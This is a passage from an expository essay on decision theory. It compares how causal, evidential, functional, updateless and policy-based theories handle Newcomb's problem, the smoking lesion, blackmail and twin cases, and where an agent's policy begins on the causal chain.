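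Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, starts from a different worry. Some philosophers hold that it is no mark against a decision rule if it leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves to a plan. Meacham rejects this, and his own proposal, as Barnett sets it out, has the agent choose a "comprehensive strategy" that assigns an act to every decision problem. She judges each strategy π by its cohesive expected utility:

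Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) × Σₒ Cᵢ(o : π) × U(o)

Each Cᵢ is a set of initial credences that the agent might have had before receiving any evidence, P(Cᵢ) is her present credence that Cᵢ is the right set, and o ranges over outcomes. In Greaves' Gym, she should apparently join regardless of the value of p, because the best comprehensive strategy includes preregistering.

The colon in the formula is deliberately ambiguous. It can stand for ordinary conditional probability, which would make the theory take the lesion into account, or for a causal supposition, which would make it ignore the lesion. Choosing a whole strategy therefore does not by itself separate prediction from mere correlation. Barnett adds, following the philosopher Preston Greene, that Newcomb's problem calls for reasoning from an earlier time, not from less evidence.

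### Putting agents into the problem

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that looked best before she made any observations. This matters in a case that Barnett calls the Curious Benefactor. A psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $5. If it lands heads, he gives her $1,000,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin lands tails, and both CDT and EDT recommend that she keep her $5. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × −$5 + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. UDT therefore recommends paying. PCDT does too, because its agent disregards anything she observes between the time of her policy and the time of her act.

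In comments beneath *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski uses UDT to answer one of MacAskill's counterexamples. An agent sees a live bomb in the left box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note saying she put the bomb there because she predicted the agent would take the right box. FDT recommends the left box, which MacAskill finds absurd. Demski replies that agents disposed to take the left box will almost never see a bomb there, so the disposition is excellent given the problem's probabilities.

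This reply reflects Demski's general view that anyone who states a decision problem should also specify a way to put agents into it predictably. Demski calls this procedure the problem's "construction" and proposes to judge agents by how well they do under it.

The demand gives a natural test for separating predictions from mere correlations. A simulator can stay accurate whatever theory the agents follow, because she runs each agent's own reasoning. But the lesion's correlation with people's choices disappears if everyone in the lesion world follows the same theory and that theory determines what they do. The correlation can be kept only if the lesion determines which theory each person follows.

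The test still leaves a choice to whoever writes down the problem. Demski says that UDT is fully defined for one-player games in tree form, where each branching point is either a move by the player or a chance event. In such a tree, a simulation of the agent counts as another of her moves, and a gene counts as a chance event. If a program works through a simplified version of her reasoning, that person has to decide whether to treat it as a move or as chance.

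The source-code test described earlier applies much the same requirement to a single agent. It counts only correlations that would persist if she freely chose the code she runs. Some of FDT's defenders go further and say that decision theory is about which code to run, not which choices to make. They describe FDT as what CDT would recommend to someone choosing her code before she enters the problem. That brings FDT very close to PCDT, since choosing code freely and setting POLICY by hand intervene on almost the same thing.

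Choosing a program can differ from choosing a policy when a predictor rewards a way of deciding. For example, a predictor might pay only agents whose code picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. An agent free to choose its code would favour the alphabetical program, although few people would call it rational. PCDT's policies specify only the act, so two agents who take the same box for different reasons have the same policy.

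*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how one could measure what a policy affects. Its graphs give each ordinary variable a second node for the rule that governs it. For a decision, this second node is the agent's decision rule, and an accurate prediction depends on that rule, not on the decision itself. To learn what a decision rule causes, experimenters would randomly assign decision rules to similar agents, much as in the trial for telling gene-readers from simulators. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory that acts on the results of such trials "updateless CDT", and it is nearly the same as PCDT.

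Causal effects of this kind come in degrees even when a device is deterministic. Suppose a device checks three signs and fills the opaque box if at least two of them point to one-boxing. Some signs are genes, which are equally likely to point either way whatever policy an experimenter assigns. The rest are answers to interview questions, each of which matches the agent's policy 90 per cent of the time. The signs are independent given the policy.

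| Signs the device uses | Chance of a full box if policy is one-boxing | Chance if policy is two-boxing | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three genes | 0.50 | 0.50 | −$1,000 |
| Two genes, one answer | 0.70 | 0.30 | $399,000 |
| One gene, two answers | 0.90 | 0.10 | $799,000 |
| Three answers | 0.972 | 0.028 | $943,000 |

The steps are large because there are only three signs. With 101 signs and the same majority rule, replacing one gene with one answer would change the advantage by at most about $64,000. Nobody has to judge how closely the device resembles the agent's reasoning, or whether it contains a model of her. PCDT therefore handles MacAskill's series of devices better than FDT does, as long as it is clear which signs come before the policy and which come after.

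### Where the policy sits in time

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) shows how much depends on that order. Spohn keeps CDT but gives the decision its own node, separate from the act. The node represents the agent's whole state of mind when she decides, including her beliefs, desires and intention. He calls the resulting diagrams reflexive decision graphs.

His clearest example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if a brain scanner finds, at midnight, that she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours, and she will be paid for the intention whether or not she drinks. If she waits until noon to decide, the scan is over and she has no reason to drink. If she makes a final decision before midnight, that decision causes both the scanner's reading and the act, and $10,000 is well worth a few hours of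 illness.

Spohn draws two causal graphs for Newcomb's problem. In the first, which he takes from the philosopher Ellery Eells, some unknown factor causes both the decision and the prediction, and the agent should take both boxes. In the second, the decision itself causes both the act and the prediction, and she should take only one. Spohn thinks the second graph is correct. But it requires her to have decided before the predictor made his forecast, and she may not hear about the boxes until she is standing in front of them.

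Spohn suggests that the agent was committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals this to her. He compares this to the way people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the matter. He admits that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account. It is plausible for someone whose settled way of choosing already determines her answer to a new problem, but much less so for someone who could still have gone either way on Monday morning.

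Barnett, who believes PCDT and Spohn's theory are equivalent, tries to specify exactly where the policy is. POLICY stands for the earliest thing that represents the physical system carrying out the agent's decision procedure. For an artificial agent, this is its original source code, which could be a file or some notes on a napkin, provided the running system derives from it. For a human, it is some collection of neurons.

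The word "represents" is there because of a point Greaves raised. In a deterministic universe, the initial state already fixes what every agent will do. If POLICY were just the earliest thing that determines an agent's choices, she would be intervening on the Big Bang. Barnett replies that the initial state neither carries out nor represents anyone's decision procedure. Similarly, an artificial agent controls its source code but not the researcher who wrote it.

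Barnett needs the word "earliest" because of a dispute about blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a researcher who can release a virus that will cost both him and a wealthy artificial agent $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He has the agent's source code and will release the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was out, so he releases it.

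Barnett discusses a variant with smaller sums, $150 and $100. The agent may rewrite itself to always refuse, but only after the researcher has copied its code. Let q be the probability that he releases the virus. If the agent treats q as fixed, rewriting itself costs $150 × q and leaving itself alone costs $100 × q, so it doesn't rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein say that policy-based CDT makes the same choice, because the agent has no causal influence over the copy. Barnett answers that POLICY is the original code, from which both the copy and the agent's later behaviour derive. If that code leads to refusal, the researcher foresees the refusal and never releases the virus.

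Both sides agree on what causes what and disagree only about which node the agent should set. The same disagreement arises over twins. Barnett describes a professor who writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, which two students copy exactly into separate machines. The professor's writing is the policy of both machines, so a PCDT agent cooperates with its twin. In another version, the professor writes only an instruction to build an agent that uses the student's favourite decision theory, and both students happen to produce the same algorithm. Each machine's policy now begins with its own student's design, so a PCDT agent defects.

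With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is better by $999,000 in the whiteboard version and worse by $1,000 in the other. The professor could gradually turn the second version into the first by writing out more and more of the algorithm for the students. On Barnett's definition, the writing becomes the policy when it completely determines the procedure, so a missing line that had nothing to do with cooperating would reverse the advice.

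MacDermott and colleagues place the node later than Barnett does. In their twin case, two agents share source code, and each agent's policy results from compiling its own copy into a running program. Setting one agent's policy doesn't affect the other agent, because the shared code is upstream of both policies, so updateless CDT defects. To make the twins cooperate, MacDermott and colleagues treat the policy as a logical variable that covers every compilation of the code. They understand FDT this way and, like Yudkowsky and Soares, admit that nobody yet knows how to discover what such a variable affects.

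The placement of the policy node also matters in Newcomb's problem. Suppose one predictor observes the running program and another compiles and runs a perfect copy of its source code. Only the observer's forecast is an effect of the compiled policy. An agent that intervenes on the compiled policy should therefore take one box when it faces the observer and both boxes when it faces the predictor that runs the copy. FDT's supporters would expect the reverse, and moving the node back to the source code removes this result.

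### When the psychologist reads a gene

In the version of Newcomb's problem that Barnett quotes, the psychologist can rely on a gene that predetermines the agent's choice. Suppose he does, and the agent knows it. Arrows run from the gene to POLICY and from POLICY to the act. Another arrow runs from the gene to the forecast, which determines what is in the opaque box. No arrow runs from POLICY to the forecast, because the psychologist looked only at the gene.

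Setting POLICY now removes the arrow from the gene to POLICY and does not change the forecast. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the forecast was, so PCDT recommends taking both boxes. Spohn's theory gives the same result, since the gene is the kind of outside factor that appears in the graph he takes from Eells.

The graph has the same shape as Barnett's graph for the smoking lesion.

| Role in the graph | Smoking lesion | Gene-reading psychologist |
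|---|---|---|
| Cause of the policy | Lesion | Gene |
| What the agent sets | Policy on smoking | Policy on boxes |
| Other effect of the cause | Cancer | Forecast, and so the contents of the box |

Anyone who uses this graph to recommend smoking has to recommend two-boxing here. The result is acceptable in itself, and pragmatic FDT also takes both boxes from a gene-reader. But the result undermines Barnett's stated reason for one-boxing, that a reliable forecast tracks whatever the agent decides. The psychologist has been right about 99 of 100 people who took the money and 99 of 100 who left it, and his record would be just as good if he had made every prediction by reading genes.

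The verdict on the quoted version can still hold, because the agent there doesn't know the predictor's method. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he used her inkblot responses, and that her policy caused those responses. Even if her policy would not affect the prediction under any other method, one-boxing is better by 0.98 × $1,000,000 ÷ 3 − $1,000, or about $326,000.

Her childhood is harder to classify as a cause or an effect of her policy. A strict upbringing that made her cautious is a cause. If she refused sweets at the age of six because she was already cautious, that refusal may be an effect. A psychologist who reads her school reports will find both kinds of evidence, often mixed together.

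Barnett could also say that a gene which completely predetermines the choice is the earliest representation of the policy, like the notes on a napkin, rather than a cause of it. Setting POLICY would then mean setting the gene, the forecast would change with it, and the agent should take one box. However, a lesion that completely determined whether people smoked would then also be a policy, and the theory would imply that people should not smoke. Barnett acknowledges this danger in a footnote, writing that the lesion intuitively influences the policy without being an essential part of it, but that where to draw the line in general appears "worryingly arbitrary".

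Restricting policies to what they prescribe for the problem at hand solved Greaves' Gym, but it makes prediction harder to separate from mere correlation. Under that restriction, Newcomb's problem has only two policies, "one box" and "both boxes", and a gene with two variants can represent the difference between them perfectly. If POLICY has to represent the agent's whole way of deciding, no single gene can represent it, but then it is unclear why her policy should leave out what she did about the gym last year.

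Barnett identifies POLICY with something physical in order to keep every arrow causal. Source code written years ago, like a gene, leads to an act only through a chain of physical causes. If policies were abstract, one could give the good reply that a policy includes its act by definition, whereas a gene leads to an act only through biology, so perhaps choosing an act amounts to choosing a policy but not a gene.

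The agent's history is one long chain of this sort, running from the start of the universe through her genes, her developing brain and her deliberation on Monday to her act. Each of these theories picks a point on the chain and counts whatever follows from it.

| Where the agent intervenes | Psychologist scanned her brain on Friday | Psychologist read her gene |
|---|---|---|
| Her act on Monday (CDT) | Both boxes | Both boxes |
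| Her brain shortly before the scan | One box | Both boxes |
| Her gene | One box | One box |

If the universe is deterministic and the agent intervenes on its initial state, the smoking lesion also counts as an effect. So MacAskill's cutoff remains, now as a choice of where on the causal chain she intervenes. The two ends of the chain are clear enough, but a human policy has no definite starting point. Suppose psychologists can scan a child's brain and predict, with 99 per cent accuracy, whether she will one-box or two-box as an adult. If her policy begins on her twelfth birthday, a scan from the day before is evidence about a cause of the policy, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. With a scan from the day after, one-boxing is better by $979,000. The definition depends on when her brain first carries out her adult decision procedure "faithfully", but children only gradually come to reason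 like the adults they will become.

An experiment can't settle the date either. Researchers could intervene at age 10, 15 or 20 to change how a random group of people make decisions, and see which interventions affect the psychologist's forecasts. If he scanned everyone at 12, only the intervention at 10 would affect his forecasts. Each trial would clearly show whether the intervention changed the forecasts, but an adult in front of the boxes would still need to know which trial was relevant to her choice.

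## Dropping the distinction

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) or causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't need to know when her policy began or whether a device runs her algorithm. Under EDT, she counts every correlation between her act and an outcome that remains after conditioning on what she knows, while under CDT she counts only what her act causes. Neither theory separates predictions from other non-causal correlations, so the values they give don't jump anywhere in MacAskill's series of devices. Both theories have their own problems, though, and some attempts to reduce them bring back a cutoff like the one FDT faces.

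### Feeling the craving

The best-known problem for EDT is the smoking lesion, where it seems to imply that people should give up a harmless pleasure for no benefit. The tickle defence is meant to show that EDT does not imply this. In the population used earlier, 400 of the 500 people with the lesion smoke, and so do 100 of the 500 without it. Suppose the lesion works by producing a craving. Everyone with the lesion has the craving, 125 of the others have it for unrelated reasons, and nobody without the craving smokes.

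| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Craving and lesion | 400 | 100 |
| Craving, no lesion | 100 | 25 |
| No craving, no lesion | 0 | 375 |

An agent who knew nothing about her cravings would learn a lot from her own choice, since 80 per cent of smokers have the lesion and only 20 per cent of non-smokers do. But if she notices the craving, she knows she is one of 625 people, of whom 80 per cent have the lesion. The share is the same among those who smoke (400 of 500) and those who refrain (100 of 125), so her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Her chance of cancer is 79.4 per cent either way. Refraining is therefore worth $206,000 and smoking $207,000, and EDT recommends smoking.

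The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a more general version, which *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt, 1988) sets out and criticises. In Eells's version, a rational agent knows that her choice depends only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and she is sufficiently aware of all three. A lesion can therefore influence her choice only through things she already knows about, so she learns nothing new about the lesion from the choice itself.

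Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, quotes David Lewis, a leading causal theorist and opponent of EDT, as accepting that this argument protects fully rational agents, if rationality includes self-knowledge. Lewis objected that a decision theory should also give good advice to people who know themselves less well. At the usual stakes, if smoking still raises an agent's estimate of her cancer risk by more than 0.1 percentage points after all her introspection, under EDT she should refrain, so the argument protects only agents who know themselves very well.

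The tickle defence also applies to predictors. If a psychologist based his forecast on beliefs and desires that the agent can observe in herself, her choice gives her no further evidence about the opaque box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. By the same reasoning, it recommends defecting against a twin. Neal's version of Newcomb's problem rules this out by requiring that nothing the agent knows about herself changes her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. For EDT, then, a lesion and a predictor differ only in how much of the correlation remains once the agent knows her own beliefs and desires. This difference is a matter of degree, which helps avoid an arbitrary cutoff, but anyone who favours EDT because it takes one box needs enough of the predictor's correlation to remain.

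### Slips between the choice and the act

Self-knowledge doesn't cover what happens after the agent has chosen. Armendt discusses Bas van Fraassen's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which a prisoner may choose one option and do the other by mistake. Each prisoner believes that her slips correlate with her twin's, although neither twin's slips cause the other's. Since a slip doesn't come from her beliefs, desires or deliberation, knowing all about these won't screen off the correlation.

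Suppose, with the million-dollar payoffs used earlier, that self-knowledge has already made the twin's choice independent of the agent's, and that she thinks each of them is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Without slips, cooperating is worth $500,000 and defecting $501,000. Now suppose that in 2 per cent of cases some disturbance makes both twins press the same button whatever they chose, "cooperate" half the time and "defect" the other half. The twin then cooperates in 51 per cent of the cases in which she cooperates and 49 per cent of those in which she defects. On EDT, cooperating is now worth $510,000 and defecting $491,000. Any such disturbance reverses EDT's advice if it occurs in more than one in 1,000 games.

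Eells and Elliott Sober replied that an agent should assume that her slips are random with respect to the outcome. If she thought that the correlation would hold however she deliberated, she would have no real decision to make, and EDT's failure there wouldn't matter. They added that problems can be more or less suitable for decision theory, and that EDT fails only to the extent that a problem is unsuitable. Armendt doubts that suitability varies in this way, and points out that, even if it does, EDT still gives bad advice in problems that are suitable to a considerable degree. In the example above, the agent's deliberation controls the button 98 per cent of the time, so she does have something to decide.

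An evidential theorist can also avoid the problem by evaluating the choice instead of the button press. The disturbance is independent of what the agent chooses, so choosing to defect comes out better by $980. This moves the object of evaluation one step back from the act, and policy-based theories move it further back.

### Judging policies as evidence

XOR Blackmail remains a problem for EDT after both of these repairs. Even if an agent knows her own mind perfectly and never acts by mistake, paying is still better news than refusing once she has received the honest letter. EDT's verdict changes if it evaluates a whole policy using the probabilities she had before the letter came. At that point, being someone who would pay is evidence only about which letters she will get, not about whether she has termites, so the policy of refusing has the higher evidential value.

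How dropping the distinction affects the smoking lesion case depends on how the lesion works. In the population above, 80 per cent of people with the craving smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. If the policy "smoke when I feel the craving" is equally common in both groups, adopting it is no evidence of a lesion, and it gains $1,000 in the 62.5 per cent of cases where she has the craving. But if the lesion shapes the policy itself, without her noticing, then from any earlier standpoint the policy is evidence of a lesion, and she should refrain. The same reasoning applies to a predictor who reads genes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that the best policy in evidential terms is then still to take one box. In causal terms, committing to one box at any time after birth would be too late.

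Evaluating policies also requires deciding how much of the agent's knowledge to set aside. MacAskill's English agent knows her nationality and therefore knows that the opaque box is empty. Under EDT, she should take both boxes. Suppose instead that she sets aside her nationality and treats herself as equally likely to be English or Scottish, and that nationality shapes people's policies whatever they later learn about themselves. One-boxing is then worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000, as calculated earlier, so she should take only the opaque box even though she knows it is empty.

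| | Evidential value of the act, given all she knows | Evidential value of the policy, from an earlier standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| XOR Blackmail, letter in hand | Pay | Refuse |
| Lesion causes a craving that she notices | Smoke | Smoke |
| Lesion shapes her policy unnoticed | Refrain | Refrain |
| Predictor reads a gene that shapes her policy | One box | One box |
| Predictor uses her nationality, which she knows | Both boxes | One box, if the standpoint comes before she knew it |

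The last row conflicts with a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which holds that an agent who is certain of what each act will bring should take the act that brings the most. A defender of policies has already given up that principle, since it also requires an agent to take both boxes when she can see the million. But she presumably doesn't want to lose $1,000 because of where she was born. To avoid that, she must say that the right standpoint comes before the letter and after the birth certificate. Nothing in EDT implies this. There may not even have been a time when she knew the predictor's rule but not her nationality, in which case she never occupied that standpoint. So when policies are evaluated evidentially, the advice doesn't change between two equally accurate devices, but it does depend on a starting point that somebody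 has to choose.

### Counting only causes

An agent who follows CDT smokes, refuses the blackmailer and takes both boxes, and doesn't need to distinguish between kinds of non-causal correlation. Critics say that CDT also leaves its followers poor. MacAskill responds with a "global" version of CDT, on which the right act, disposition, rule or character is in each case the one with the best expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, because other people can often tell what sort of person they are dealing with.

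As with the binding commitments discussed earlier, it is worth acquiring a disposition to one-box before the forecast, but never worth acquiring one to refrain from smoking. Global CDT therefore distinguishes the predictor from the lesion when it evaluates dispositions, using only ordinary causation.

It also avoids the problem of deciding when a policy was adopted. In the case of the psychologist who scans children's brains at twelve, a one-boxing disposition may be worth $979,000 if acquired at ten but may cost $1,000 if acquired at fifteen. We can accept both figures because the adult in front of the boxes doesn't have to base her decision on either.

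For the same reason, global CDT doesn't help a person who wants to be told to take one box. If she has the best disposition, she will take one box, which global CDT calls the wrong act. MacAskill accepts this and denies that it is paradoxical, since the irrational act and the rational disposition behind it are different things. He similarly distinguishes a standard of success from a method for meeting it. Checkmate determines who has won at chess, but a player does better by following rules of thumb about rooks and queens. The comparison is less helpful when the player sees a mate in one, because she should then ignore the rules of thumb and play it. By CDT's standard, an agent who sees a free $1,000 should likewise take it, whatever her disposition.

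### A seller who predicts the buyer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case in which an agent could walk away without loss but, according to CDT, should not. This counts against a defense causal theorists often give, that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people and CDT makes the best of a bad situation.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, so whichever box the buyer takes has a 0.25 probability of containing $3. The expected value of buying it is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so EDT recommends buying nothing.

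CDT treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is one half or more. The buyer expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

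A second version turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, offers on Monday to cancel the sale for $0.20, and holds the sale on Tuesday. On Monday the buyer expects to buy a box the next day and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer attribute the loss to using CDT on Tuesday, since an agent who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

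The seller needs very little accuracy, which answers the objection that nobody could predict a careful buyer so well. If she is right 51 per cent of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. CDT then values one box at a cent or more above its price, and the buyer loses about a cent on average. People are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, over about 2.2 million rounds, had won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost.

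A buyer could also toss a coin. As in Random Coin, though, CDT never strictly prefers the coin, and allows it only when the boxes look equally good. An extra cent in one box may be enough to make CDT reject the coin. The seller can also watch for coin-tossing and empty both boxes if she sees it. Tossing the coin would then cause the boxes to be emptied, so a CDT buyer avoids it and picks a box in the predictable way.

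The remaining option is to accept that buying is right. Armendt argued this way in 1988 about a milder case, in which CDT can recommend an act that the agent would regret as soon as she settled on it. As in Death in Damascus, the reasoning is that the advice is right given what she believes when she chooses. This position is consistent, but a buyer who holds it will keep paying the seller.

These bets also threaten theories that ignore only some non-causal correlations. Suppose a gene inclines people, without their noticing, toward the left-hand or the right-hand box when they have no other reason to prefer one. A seller who reads the gene predicts 75 per cent of buyers correctly. Under FDT and Barnett's policy-based theory, the gene doesn't depend on the buyer's algorithm or policy, so each box seems to have a one-half probability of holding the money and an expected gain of $0.50. A follower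 of either theory therefore buys and loses $0.25 on average, as a follower of CDT does. FDT's defenders could answer that the correlation would break down among people who reason as they do. It might, but the gene affects the choice only when reasoning favours neither box, so reasoning is unlikely to remove its influence.

### An agent who may be the simulation

Neal's argument about conscious simulations offers a way to stay with CDT and still take one box from some predictors. If the agent thinks she is as likely to be the simulation as the original, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, with no appeal to anything but causes. (This assumes that a simulated agent cares about the original's money. One who cared only about her own short future would have no reason to oblige.)

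To ask how far this reasoning extends, Cooper and colleagues next consider a predictor who is 75 per cent accurate. He tosses a coin. After heads he fills the opaque box at random, and after tails he simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent's probability of being the simulation is now controversial. She could reason that she faces the boxes however the coin lands, so the probability of tails remains one half, and split that half equally between the simulation and the original, which gives one quarter. Or she could count the three places where she might be (the original after heads, the original after tails and the simulation after tails), each equally likely to occur, which gives one third. Philosophers call the second answer "thirding".

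At the usual stakes, the agent takes one box on either answer. If the transparent box holds $400,000, the two answers lead to different choices. One-boxing is then worth $750,000 as a policy, and two-boxing $650,000. With a probability of one third, the causal advantage of one-boxing is about $333,000 − $267,000, which is positive, so she takes one box. With one quarter, it is $250,000 − $300,000, which is negative, so she takes both. In this case, thirding leads the causal agent to follow the best policy, which is one-boxing.

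It also reproduces the calculation with d, the strength of dependence. If the predictor simulates her with probability d and otherwise tosses a fair coin, her probability of being the simulation is d/(1 + d) under thirding. She should take one box when d exceeds 0.001, as under FDT.

Cooper and colleagues then consider almost any form of dependence. Let p be the probability that the agent takes some act. The behavior of other parts of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, depends on p. The question is whether a causal agent can hold beliefs about where she is that make the best policy stable, so that she has no reason to depart from it if she expects to follow it.

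| How the other process depends on p | Result |
|---|---|
| As a polynomial in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients | A model with a fixed number of simulations reproduces it exactly, and the best policy is stable |
| Continuously | Models with more and more simulations approach it, and have stable policies that approach the best ones |
| Smoothly enough to have a derivative everywhere | Suitable beliefs exist without any explicit simulations, and the best policy is stable |
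| With sudden jumps | In some problems, no reasonable beliefs make the best policy stable |

In the last row, "reasonable" means that the agent gives some probability to being an exact copy of herself if one may exist, and none to being in a situation that can't occur. The positive results also require that each copy randomises independently of the others.

A stable policy can still be a bad one, as one of their own examples shows. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who wakes twice, remembers nothing of the first waking, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. On each waking, the twin behaves as though she ran three simulations of the agent, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. The two wakings make six simulations alongside one original, so the agent's probability of being a simulation is 6/7. Each player gets 3 if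 both cooperate and 2 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which earns 2.19 on average. Never cooperating earns 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36 earns 1.68, the least of any policy. All three are stable, so a causal agent can end up at any of them.

### Which processes could be her

The condition about jumps concerns small changes in the agent's policy, not small changes in the predictor. It therefore doesn't answer MacAskill's objection, which involves devices that all respond to the agent in some way but differ in how they work. The question for those devices is which of them the agent might be.

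One natural answer is that she could only be something with experiences like hers. That brings back the difficulty in Neal's argument of identifying the first device with a mind that she might be. At that device, her probability of being the predictor's process jumps from 0 to about 0.495, and the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to about $494,000. If she is unsure which device it is, her uncertainty would smooth the change, but defenders of FDT can say the same about its cutoff.

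This answer is also too narrow for some of the cases that motivated the proposal. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who wear differently coloured shoes. Each twin can see that she isn't the other, so she has only the usual causal reasons and defects. To avoid this result, Cooper and colleagues let the agent identify with things that don't share her observations. They suggest that behaviour may be what matters, and that she should perhaps identify with a prediction that is sure to match her act even if nobody simulated her.

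That removes the cutoff, but it applies to far more than twins. Their mathematics doesn't specify why a process depends on her policy, and they mean dependence in an evidential sense. If the agent doesn't know her own eye colour, a predictor who goes by eye colour matches her policy just as often as an equally accurate simulator. She would then have to assign a probability of 0.495 to being, in effect, a chart of eye colours. In the lesion world, if the lesion shapes people's policies, she would have to accept that she might be the lesion and refrain from smoking to avoid causing cancer. Few causal theorists will accept this. If they draw a line somewhere between the simulation and the lesion, they need a reason to draw it there, so they face MacAskill's question again.

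### Causation from the agent's standpoint

Price argues that counting all correlations and counting only causes, treated so far as rival policies, are the same policy when properly understood. The argument starts with a case about chance, in which someone offers bets on a fair coin, paying $100 for a correct bet on heads and $50 for a correct bet on tails. Going by the chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. A reliable seer then reveals that, whenever the agent bets, the coin lands tails 99 per cent of the time. Going by this evidence, a bet on heads is worth $1 and a bet on tails $49.50.

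Lewis held that evidence of this kind overrides known chances, which suggests that the agent should bet on tails. Yet if she may also decline to bet, Lewis's version of CDT recommends heads, because the seer's news is only about what happens given that the agent bets. Price concludes that Lewis's two views conflict, and proposes to treat causation as Lewis treats chance. We care about chances because we use them to set our confidence. Similarly, on Price's view, the role of causal facts is to guide how confident an agent should be of an outcome, given that she acts in a certain way. B then depends causally on A if an expert advising someone on whether to bring about A would give B a different probability given A.

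If Newcomb's predictor is a genuine seer, the agent's choice does affect what is in the opaque box, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking only that box. One can still reserve the word "cause" for the ordinary relation, but Price thinks that anyone who does so should stop treating that relation as an infallible guide to action.

The lesion, however, doesn't become an effect of smoking. Price holds that an agent makes a mistake about probability if she takes her own smoking as evidence of a lesion, because her act is up to her while she deliberates and she should treat it as having no earlier cause. A thought experiment makes this more concrete. If people were randomly assigned to smoke or refrain, the two groups would have lesions equally often, but if they were randomly assigned to take one box or both, a seer would still have filled the right boxes.

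Price acknowledges that a boundary lies between these cases and that some variants of Newcomb's problem will be hard to classify. The boundary may be gradual. Suppose the opaque box is full for 60 per cent of the people assigned to take one box and 40 per cent of those assigned to take both. One-boxing is then worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000, and devices with slightly different results would give slightly different figures. An experiment could in principle measure these percentages, although Price warns that the random device might share a hidden cause with the outcome or disturb the predictor.

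The boundary falls in an unexpected place. Price expects any halfway realistic predictor to fail when a random device makes the choice. A machine that simulates the agent's deliberation perfectly but can't foresee how a coin will land would be right only half the time in such a trial. By that test, the full simulation is in the same class as the gene, and she should take both boxes from every device in MacAskill's series. Yet as long as she reasons instead of tossing a coin, the simulation matches her reasoning whatever she concludes, and she can't see its forecast first and then defy it. To her, its forecast seems to depend on her choice as much as a seer's would. Price treats a random choice as another way of deliberating, so that a correlation which survives deliberation must also survive the coin. That is true of a seer but not of a simulator, which is the predictor FDT's defenders had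 in mind.
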